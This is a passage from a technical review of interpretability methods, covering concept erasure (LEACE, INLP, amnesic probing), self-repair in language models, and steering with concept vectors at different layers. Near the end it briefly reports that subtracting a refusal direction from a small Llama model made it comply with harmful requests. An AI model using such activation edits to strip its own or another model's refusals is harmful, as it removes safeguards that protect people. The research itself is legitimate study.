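Errors can arise when the images used to learn a concept differ from those in the task. A "striped" concept learned from abstract patterns, for example, may not carry over to striped squares. To estimate this risk, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a second classifier to tell the two sets of images apart from their activations. If its error rate is $e$, the estimated divergence is $2(1 - 2e)$, which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. On Elements, this estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy. It requires no concept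 labels for the task, so a researcher could compute it at every layer.

The other source is systematic error in the labels. With $\tilde c$ for the supplied label and $c^*$ for the true one, training on the wrong labels still finds the right concept scores if

$$\text{average of } (\tilde c - c^*)\, a = 0,$$

meaning that the errors are unrelated to the activations. Random mistakes satisfy this approximately, which is why wrong labels on a quarter of the data did so little harm. A labeller that marks "boat" whenever it sees water violates it, and the vector for "boat" then partly detects water.

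Other results in the same experiment show that no single check is enough. The vectors trained with random label noise had a cosine similarity of only 0.02 to the reference vectors, yet they read 98% of concepts correctly. Grounding DINO's label errors had the lowest average correlation with the activations (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so it is the preferred labeller by that criterion. Its labels also led to the most accurate concept readings of the three, but by far the worst result with the correct rule. Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present. Most concepts are absent from any one image, so a model can miss many that are present and still get most of its yes-or-no answers right.

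## Removing a concept from one layer or from all

A network that relies on stripes to recognise zebras should get worse at recognising them once it can no longer tell whether stripes are present. Removal experiments use this idea to test whether a network uses a concept. The argument has four premises:

1. If a network uses a concept at some layer, its output depends on the information about the concept there.
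2. The edit removes this information.
3. The edit leaves all other information unchanged.
4. Nothing elsewhere in the network supplies the concept afterwards.

The first premise is close to a definition, but the others can all fail. The output may stay the same even though the network uses the concept, because the edit leaves some of the information in place or another layer holds a copy. If the edit damages other information, the output may change even when the network doesn't use the concept.

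### Projection, repeated projection and LEACE

In the toy network, layer 2 holds $(c,\ s + c)$ and the output is the second number. Perfectly removing $c$ should therefore change the output from $s + c$ to $s$.

The simplest edit projects out the classifier's vector, $(1, 0)$, which leaves $(0,\ s + c)$. The output does not change. The removal is also incomplete, because a sum of 2 or −2 still determines $c$, while a sum of 0 gives no information about it. Someone who saw only the sum could guess $c$ correctly 75% of the time.

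Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects out the directions the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It repeats this until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. In the toy network, the second classifier uses $(0, 1)$, and projecting that out leaves $(0, 0)$, which removes the concept along with all other information.

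LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, looks for the smallest edit that does the job. The paper that introduced it, *LEACE* (2023), gives the formula

$$r(a) = a - W^{+} P\, W\,(a - \bar a).$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average activation. The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ keeps only the directions that are correlated with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept with difference of means $\delta$, and activations whose covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is invertible, this simplifies to

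$$r(a) = a - \frac{\delta \cdot \Sigma^{-1}(a - \bar a)}{\delta \cdot \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\ \delta.$$

In the toy network, $\delta$ points along $(1, 1)$ and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ along $(1, 0)$. LEACE therefore reads $c$ from the first number and subtracts $c\,(1, 1)$ from the activation. This leaves $(0, s)$, so the output becomes $s$, as it should.

| Edit at layer 2 | Activation afterwards | Best guess of $c$ | Output |
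|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(c,\ s+c)$ | 100% | $s+c$ |
| Project out $(1,0)$ | $(0,\ s+c)$ | 75% | $s+c$ |
| INLP | $(0,\ 0)$ | 50% | $0$ |
| Project out the difference of means | $(-s/2,\ s/2)$ | 50% | $s/2$ |
| LEACE | $(0,\ s)$ | 50% | $s$ |

LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the edited activations better than a constant guess, because LEACE gives inputs with and without the concept the same average activation. With a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used to train most probes, a linear classifier's average loss on a group of activations is at least its loss on the group's mean. If both groups have the same mean, the classifier can do no better than one constant prediction. *LEACE* also proves that equal means are necessary for this guarantee, and that no other edit of the form $Ma + b$ makes the means equal with a smaller average squared change.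 In the toy network, the average squared change is 2 for LEACE and 2.5 for projecting out the difference of means.

The guarantee does not cover nonlinear functions of a layer's activations, such as the rest of the network. In the version of the toy network that squares its output, the result depends entirely on whether $c$ and $s$ agree. But the agreeing and disagreeing inputs already have the same average at layer 1, $(0, 0)$, so LEACE would change nothing there. Even a linear probe for agreement would keep its 75% accuracy, because the guarantee covers convex losses, not accuracy.

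Preventing nonlinear readers from recovering the concept is harder. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects activations into fewer dimensions and finds that the concept gets steadily harder to recover as fewer dimensions remain, so more complete removal also discards more of the other information. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear reader without doing damage, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data were generated.

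Researchers also need to check erasure on new examples, because an eraser equalises the averages only for the examples used to fit it. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) used separate sets of examples to fit the eraser, train a new probe and test that probe. It also tested a softer filter, which shrinks some directions without deleting them. The new probes averaged 89.3% accuracy both with and without the filter, since a new probe can use larger weights to compensate for the shrinking.

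Even a successful LEACE edit can damage other concepts. Suppose the output is just $s$ (the second number in layer 2 minus the first), and $c$ and $s$ are equal in nine cases out of ten. LEACE turns layer 2 into $(0,\ s - 0.8c)$, so the output becomes $s - 0.8c$. In nine cases out of ten, the output shrinks from ±1 to ±0.2, even though the network doesn't use $c$. A better eraser couldn't avoid this, because $s$ alone predicts $c$ with 90% accuracy, so preventing every linear classifier from detecting stripes also removes most of the information about grass.

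### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied the removal test to BERT. It used INLP to erase six linguistic properties, one at a time, from the last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main version, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before the erasure was 94%.

Erasing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reduced the model's accuracy to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. Erasing information about where phrases begin raised accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%, although a probe could predict this property with 85% accuracy (guessing would give 59%). Across the six properties, probe accuracy was essentially unrelated to the effect of removal.

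The errors were also the kind expected from a model that has lost information about which part of speech belongs in a gap. In a second version with the target word hidden, erasing part-of-speech information made BERT replace "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number of noun or verb predictions rose from 200 to 3,982.

INLP also damages other information, so the size of these effects is doubtful. To erase grammatical roles, which have 41 classes, it removed 738 directions from BERT activations that have only 768 entries. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments with other erasers. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of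 the rest. The table shows word-prediction accuracy in percent.

| Edit | Grammatical roles | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random, matched to INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Random, matched to mean projection | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Random, matched to LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

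For two of the three properties, random removal did more harm than INLP, so the INLP results are not evidence that BERT uses those two. With LEACE and mean projection, erasing the property did more harm than random removal in every case. These results still support the conclusion that BERT uses the properties, but the apparent effect of grammatical roles falls from 85 percentage points to 7 or 15, depending on the method.

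Both studies also gave the true labels back to the edited model and retrained its final step. After LEACE, accuracy rose to almost 97% for all three properties, so the missing labels were enough to explain the drop in accuracy. This control is lenient, though, because the labels are help that the original model never had, and they can hide some damage to other information.

### Concepts that come back at later layers

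Elazar and colleagues also erased properties at earlier layers and trained new probes on the layers after the edit. With the words visible, BERT largely recovered coarse parts of speech after an edit at any of the first seven layers, and the later probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. After edits at higher layers, the loss was 17 to 46 points. With the words hidden, the pattern reversed. After an edit at layer 2, later probes reached only 33 to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% from always guessing the most common class.

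A later layer cannot recover information that is absent from its entire input, so recovery shows that the removal was incomplete. Some information must have survived in nonlinear form, or in the special marker tokens that the researchers left unedited. BERT could still distinguish words to some extent, and could recover the information that "dog" is a noun.

The choice of eraser also affects which layer seems to matter. In *LEACE*'s replication, INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most harm at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, had only mild effects up to layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11. INLP's effect probably peaked at layer 6 because it also damaged other information.

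*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), a more recent study, used LEACE at each of BERT's 12 layers and compared it with random erasure matched for the amount of activation removed. This is a stricter control than matching the number of directions, because a random direction usually carries little of the activation. Erasing negation at layer 6 reduced accuracy from 59% to 45.7% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. But averaged over the deeper layers, the erasure helped slightly, which the paper attributes to removing misleading similarities between sentences. A test of only one layer could therefore have shown either harm or benefit, depending on the layer.

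### When later layers compensate

Even a complete removal can have a small effect if later layers respond to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named athlete plays. For each layer they measured two things:

- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted token, with all other layers held fixed.
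- The total effect is the change in that score when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let later layers respond.

They expected the total effect to be at least as large, since disabling a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it. The effect was smaller for most layers and prompts. In one example, disabling the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, so dropout could not have caused the effect.

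Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) on ordinary text, in models including Pythia-1B and Llama-7B. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair occurred in many later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a helpful head sometimes raised the correct token's score.

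Part of this compensation is simple arithmetic. The model divides the final residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length, and removing a head usually makes the stream shorter. If the new divisor is $S'$, the change in score without any other response is

$$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If the score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S' = 1.02$, removing the head lowers the score by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as only a rough indication. They also found small sets of neurons that normally counteract a head and do so less after its removal.

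### Backups and counterweights

How compensation affects the removal test depends on what the later components were doing before the edit. Suppose a concept adds 1 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 whenever the concept is present. Removing the concept lowers the score by 0.3, which is the concept's true effect in the intact network. If the later neuron is instead a dormant backup that adds 0.7 only when the concept is missing, the score still falls by 0.3, but the concept's true effect in the intact network is 1. Removing only the later neuron distinguishes the two cases, because it raises the score by 0.7 in the first and doesn't change it in the second.

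Two studies from 2026 disagree about which case is typical. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, examine how GPT-2-small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Removing the three attention heads that mainly supply "Mary" lowers the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 out of 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. To find backups, they measure how much more important each head becomes after the first three are removed. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, did not reveal the backups, so the response depends on which heads are removed and not only on how much the removal disturbs the model. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for an image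 model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition that was there all along. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and varied the signal in the one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. Its strength $\lambda$ ran from 1 (unchanged) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (reversed). For each later direction, they fitted a line to its contribution to the verdict:

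$$E(\lambda) = \text{baseline} + \gamma\lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma$ means that the direction counteracts the signal. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted results at strengths not used in the fit. A backup that switched on only after the signal had disappeared would have produced a bend instead of a straight line.

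Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The experiments may not conflict, since reversing a signal may not shorten the residual stream as much as removing a head does. Ahmad and colleagues also studied only one task. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) allows that released opposition, backups and rescaling may all occur at the same time. In GPT-2 XL, it reports heads that normally lower the correct answer's lead by 0.41, and disabling ten heads that retrieve the answer removes 0.32 of that reduction.

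Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote something in the direction of the missing contribution instead. A concept vector found right after one layer may therefore be partly gone a layer later, even without any edit.

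Most of these experiments disable layers, heads or neurons, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the same happens when a researcher removes a feature. It seems likely, because later layers respond to changes in the residual stream whatever their cause, but the 70% figure should not be applied to concept vectors.

### What an unchanged output means

If erasing a concept at layer 10 does not change the output, the safest conclusion is that the network did not need the linearly readable information about the concept at that layer, given everything else available to it. The network may have used the concept earlier, kept a nonlinear copy of it, or relied on a backup mechanism.

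Erasing phrase boundaries at BERT's last layer did no harm when the words were visible, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them only in earlier layers. When the words were hidden, erasure had the largest effect in the middle layers, at layer 6 for the end of a phrase and at layers 5 and 7 for its start, though the effect for starts was small.

If the output stays the same after the edit, training new probes can help explain why. If a nonlinear probe can still detect the concept at the edited layer, the removal was incomplete. If only probes at later layers can detect it, the network has probably rebuilt the concept from information that the first probe missed. If no probe can detect it at the edited layer or later, the unchanged output is much stronger evidence that the network doesn't use the concept, though a backup mechanism could still produce the right output without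 representing the concept again.

Henry reports that when a language model encodes a concept redundantly, removing the concept suppresses it equally well whichever layer is edited, while in other models the effect depends on the layer.

### Erasing at every layer

Because a concept can be copied across layers or recovered after it is erased, a researcher can erase it at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. The researcher fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, runs the edited activations through to the next layer, fits a new eraser there, and continues to the last layer. Each edit changes the activations that later layers produce, so erasers fitted to the original network could fail to remove the concept from the edited one.

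They scrubbed parts of speech from seven language models and measured the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. As controls, they removed random directions at every layer and tried SAL, an older eraser that also blocks linear classifiers but does not adjust for correlations between entries of the activation. The table shows four of the models, and its last column gives the loss of a baseline that predicts tokens only from their frequency.

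| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |

Random removal did almost no harm, so the models do depend on something that LEACE removed. But the increases in loss probably overstate how much they depend on parts of speech. LEACE and SAL both block every linear reader, but in LLaMA 7B the loss rose by 1.04 bits with LEACE and 2.55 bits with SAL. At least 1.5 bits of SAL's effect must therefore come from its wider damage, and LEACE's effect may also include some damage of this kind.

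After LEACE, Pythia 6.9B had a loss of 3.57, which is worse than the baseline that uses only token frequencies. Two other Pythia models also did worse than this baseline. The baseline uses no information about parts of speech in the context, so removing that information can't by itself explain losses this high. Scrubbing must have disrupted something else, perhaps by pushing activations outside their normal range.

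Small amounts of damage also add up. If each edit weakened an unrelated signal by 3%, only $0.97^{32} \approx 38\%$ of it would remain after 32 layers. Scrubbing also damages information that is correlated with the concept. "The" is always a determiner, so making determiners and nouns look alike on average also makes it harder to tell "the" from "dog", and scrubbing does this at every layer. The random control doesn't detect this problem, because random directions have no particular connection to word identity.

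*LEACE* calls for testing much narrower concepts and checking whether behaviour changes as expected, as in Harding's example of singular and plural verbs. A rise in overall loss could come from either the expected change or general damage.

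## Steering a concept at different depths

Unlike erasure, steering adds more of a concept. For example, adding a "Paris" vector to a language model's activations might make it place Big Ben in Paris, which shows that the vector affects the output. The size of the effect depends heavily on the layer, and steering often works best at a different layer from the one where a probe detects the concept best.

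### Layer sweeps

A layer sweep repeats the steering experiment at every depth. For each layer, the researcher fits a vector, adds it at several strengths $\alpha$ and lets the model write. A judge, usually another language model, then scores the text for concept expression $C$ and fluency $F$. Neither score is enough alone. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, amplified a feature for hair in a Gemma 2 model. At a moderate strength, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at a high one it just repeated the word "hair". Researchers often combine the scores in a harmonic mean, $2CF/(C+F)$, which is low whenever either score is low. These invented scores show how it behaves:

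| Strength | Concept | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Strong | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

Using the same steering strength $\alpha$ at every layer would make the comparison unfair, because activations usually grow with depth, which makes $\alpha$ smaller relative to them in later layers. The researcher therefore picks the best strength for each layer on one set of prompts and reports its score on another.

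Most sweeps change both the layer where the vector is added and the vector itself. In a residual stream, adding layer 10's vector at layer 20 can separate the two effects. If that works as well as adding layer 20's own vector, the difference between the two layers comes from where the vector is added, not from how it was fitted.

### Good readers, poor steerers

*AxBench* (2025) gave strong evidence of a gap between reading and steering. It tests both on the same 500 concepts, at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. For steering, a judge gives each text 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria, which are expressing the concept, fluency and following the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three.

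Linear probes and differences of means detected concepts almost equally well, but differences of means steered better. Averaged over the four layers, the chance that a detector ranked a text with the concept above one without it was 0.940 for probes and 0.942 for differences of means. For steering, probes scored 0.098 and differences of means scored 0.239. Steering scores also varied with depth. In Gemma-2-9B, the difference of means scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07, far higher than any vector.

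Similarly, the Gemma-3 preference probes from an earlier section steered best nine layers before the layer where they read preferences best.

An older paper, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), studied edits to a model's weights instead of its activations. It used 652 facts that the language model GPT-J could state correctly, such as which country Paris is in. To locate each fact, the researchers used causal tracing: they added random noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original MLP outputs around one layer and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Separately, they edited the MLP weights at one layer to make the model give a false answer, and measured the increase in that answer's probability as a fraction of the maximum possible increase.

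Tracing a fact to a layer did little to predict how well editing that layer would change the fact. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

Editing succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, with average scores above 96%. Most of the 94.7% therefore probably reflects the failure at the last layer, and scores so close to the maximum leave little variation for tracing to predict. Still, edits worked even at layers where tracing found little of the fact, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored at that layer. Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with other editing methods, models and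 datasets.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, work out how a small step along a vector affects a language model's next word. They choose a set of tokens that express the concept and measure the concept's expression by the total probability of those tokens. Let $r_i$ be 1 if token $i$ is in the set and 0 otherwise, and let $z_i$ and $p_i$ be the token's score and probability.

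The Jacobian $J$ is the table of all the derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation, $J_{ij} = \partial z_i / \partial a_j$. It has a row for each token and a column for each entry of the activation. A small step $v$ changes the scores by

$$\Delta z \approx Jv.$$

The model turns scores into probabilities with $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Differentiating this gives

$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\,\big(\Delta z_i - \overline{\Delta z}\big), \qquad \overline{\Delta z} = \sum_k p_k\, \Delta z_k.$$

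So a token becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than the average, weighted by probability. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives

$$\sum_i r_i\, \Delta p_i \;\approx\; \sum_i p_i\, r_i\,\big(\Delta z_i - \overline{\Delta z}\big) = \text{Cov}_p(r, Jv).$$

This is the covariance between being a concept token and gaining in score. Any covariance equals two standard deviations times a correlation, so

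$$\text{effect} \;\approx\; \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}} \;\cdot\; \underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \;\cdot\; \underbrace{\text{Corr}_p(r, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}.$$

Capacity measures how much the step changes the scores relative to one another. Responsiveness is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the concept's current probability. It is largest at $q = 0.5$ and close to zero when the concept is almost impossible or almost certain. Alignment measures whether the gains go to the concept's tokens or to others.

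A model with only three possible next words, "striped", "spotted" and "plain", shows how each can fail. The concept is "striped", and the other two words share the remaining probability equally.

| Probability of "striped" | Score changes (striped, spotted, plain) | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 | +0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.2, 0.4, 0 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
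| 0.5 | 0, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −1 | −0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1 | +0.002 |

In the second row, the score for "striped" rises but its probability doesn't, because the score for "spotted" rises more. The factors are not entirely separate, since in the last row the same score changes have less capacity when "striped" is unlikely, because capacity is weighted by probability too.

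Shafran and Geva tested the decomposition on 50 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They took difference-of-means vectors from about 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95% of the way through each model and steered with them on 16,000 passages of web text. They then compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Relative to cases where all three were high, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering suppressed the concept.

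The formula partly guarantees this pattern, since a product is small when one factor is small. The formula is exact only for tiny steps, but the experiment shows that it also predicts the effect of the larger steps used in steering. The comparison held the layer fixed, so the 84% and 95% describe differences between passages and positions, not between depths.

In any one context, the output responds strongly to only a few of several thousand directions, effectively 8 to 13 in the early layers and 37 to 97 in the late ones. The most effective direction for a concept also changes with the context. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in two different passages were nearly perpendicular, and a direction taken from another passage had less than a tenth of the alignment of the passage's own best direction. In later layers, this rose to at most 40%. A single fixed vector per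 layer therefore can't match the best direction in every context, and the mismatch is larger in early layers.

In the toy network, the maximum-margin vector has no effect at layer 2 because of low capacity. The output responds only to the second number at that layer.

Shafran and Geva address this by training the probe only within the 128 directions of highest average capacity. The resulting "causal probes" improved steering scores by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, mostly in early and middle layers. Their median detection accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. They often steered about as well as a difference of means, so the gain may be small for someone who already uses that simpler method.

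Restricting the toy probe in the same way leaves only $(0, 1)$, the grass direction. A probe along it detects stripes with 75% accuracy, and a step along it raises the output by 1, as it should. The restriction has therefore fixed the steering by replacing the concept of stripes with grass. Any method that selects directions for their effect on the output runs this risk.

### When more of the vector gives less of the behaviour

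In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly, as did the difference of means. Adding this difference made the model refuse less often and make up more answers, the reverse of what one might expect.

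Galeone and colleagues also built a refusal direction from the output map by subtracting the weights of words that open a compliant answer from the weights of words that open a refusal. Its cosine similarity was −0.06 with the difference of means and 0.12 with a detection direction built from opening words. The model apparently represents a place's unfamiliarity along one direction and refusal along another, so steering along the first may not produce movement along the second.

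Their contrasting case is output format. When asked for JSON, a data format, the model always wrapped it in a code block. A direction built from the two possible opening symbols detected this behavior. Adding that direction at layers 20 to 25 eliminated the behavior, which none of 100 random directions did.

Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detecting and a steering direction does not predict whether steering works. Format is easy to steer, even though its difference of means is nearly perpendicular to the direction that controls it. Many directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other can detect the same thing, so there is no single detecting direction to measure the angle from.

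They also tried tilting the detection direction by 15 degrees towards refusal. On 30 harder questions about invented facts, refusals rose from 13% to 60%, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. This test was small and compared the tilted vector only with no steering, so it doesn't show how much the tilt contributed. In a smaller trial with 20 invented places, refusals had reached 85% with the untilted direction and 90% with the tilted one, a difference of one question.

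### Predicting the layer

A sweep takes a lot of compute, so a way to predict the best layer with less would be useful. Billa proposes using the logit lens, which applies the model's own output map to a layer, because part of any vector added to a residual stream passes directly to the output. If the output map turns the vector into a higher score for the target word, steering should work.

To compare concepts, Billa built families of prompts with two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", with balanced groups and matching templates. Across about 24 such families in each of five models, the lens's peak accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Across the original families, which differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant ($p = 0.54$).

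Billa takes the low correlation as a sign that differences in task structure hide the real relationship. That may be right, but anyone testing a new concept has to work without controlling for those differences. The high correlation is also partly due to the many controlled families that have near-zero lens accuracy and hardly steer at all. Among families above 10% lens accuracy, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, though it stays at 0.84 or more in the other three models.

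Results for choosing a layer within one concept look better at first. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at the middle layer, which is the usual choice, changed the target's probability by 0.000 for four of the original families and by 0.006 for arithmetic. The table shows the change at layers chosen in other ways.

| Family | Best of all layers | Highest lens accuracy, excluding the last layer | Always layer 24 | Most accurate trained probe |
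|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not tested |
| Analogy | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not tested |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Choosing a layer with the lens gives the best one or comes very close, but so does always choosing the second-to-last layer, which requires no measurement. Lens accuracy and the effect of steering both rise with depth, and Billa finds that their correlation falls from 0.78 to 0.51 after accounting for layer number, though these are different kinds of correlation. For geography, the remaining correlation is not significant. For that concept, choosing by the lens also gave the last layer, where steering had almost no effect, until Billa excluded that layer.

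Some steering failures have a clear cause. The lens distinguished "even" from "odd" in a moderate share of prompts, but steering towards "odd" did nothing, because the output map ranked "odd" below 13,000th among the words that the vector promotes. The gender result is harder to explain. Billa reports a weak effect and attributes it to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4. But by Shafran and Geva's formula, steering has close to its largest effect when it starts from that probability, and gender has one of the larger effects (0.151) in Billa's full list of families.

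### Answers longer than one token

Because the lens checks only single tokens, Billa's predictor leaves out most concepts that people want to steer. A model can express honesty or sarcasm, for example, in many ways over several sentences. Billa suggests extending the predictor by averaging the lens over successive tokens, checking only the first token of a longer answer, or adding up the probabilities of all suitable tokens. The last option resembles Shafran and Geva's token sets. Shafran and Geva also extend their formula to later tokens by adding up the effects at each position, since a vector may have no effect on the next word but a considerable effect five words later.

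Billa's only example with a longer behaviour is refusal in a small Llama model. Subtracting the refusal direction at layer 13 made the model comply with harmful requests, but subtracting it at layer 0 changed nothing. Across layers, the effect had a correlation of 0.945 with how well the direction separated harmful from harmless requests. This is encouraging and shows that reading and steering sometimes improve together, but it doesn't test the proposed predictor, because separation measures how well the concept can be read rather than what the lens measures.

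*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports results that seem to contradict Billa's. Nadaf steered six models on twelve tasks, such as naming a country's capital and forming the past tense. The steering used "function vectors", the differences of means between prompts with worked examples of a task and prompts without them. These vectors worked best in early layers, but the lens decoded the answers only in late ones. For the past tense in one Llama model, the best steering layer was about 14 on average, and the lens first decoded the answers at layer 24.

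The difference between the two kinds of vector probably explains most of the conflict. Billa's vectors push towards a particular answer, such as "Paris", and can work close to the output. A function vector pushes towards a task, such as "name the capital", which the remaining layers must then carry out. Steering at the depth where the answer is readable would therefore be the wrong choice for a task.

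Nadaf's most striking claim is less secure. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 gave 88% correct answers, but the lens had the right token in its top ten for at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer, or 7.8% after steering. At the last layer the lens is the model's output, so if the model answers correctly, the answer should appear there. The mismatch probably comes from the scoring. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five tokens, while the lens reading counted only if it had the answer's first token in the very next position, so a model that continues with "the city of Paris" can pass the steering test and fail the lens test.

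### A sweep that finds nothing

A model may still represent a concept even if steering fails at every layer. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B and varied only the token from which they took the activations. All the candidates were formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, where the model's reply begins. For fears, such as a fear of marriage, steering succeeded for 74.5% of concepts with the first of these tokens and 10.3% with the token two places later. For moods, it succeeded for 72.5% with the first token and 99.0% with the later one.

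Choosing the token at each layer by how strongly it attended to the words that introduced the concept raised overall success from 49.3% to 78.2%. Also changing the training labels and the choice of layers raised it to about 95%. A researcher who tested every layer but used the wrong token would have rejected hundreds of concepts that the model can express.

The choice of SAE feature can matter just as much. Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the input, from output features, which promote particular words in the output. They scored 100 features at each layer of two Gemma 2 models and rarely found one that did both. Input features dominated the first half of the network, and output features dominated the last third. A layer-8 feature that responded to the word "primary" was no use for steering. At high strength it made the model write "school"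 repeatedly, as if it were completing "primary school".

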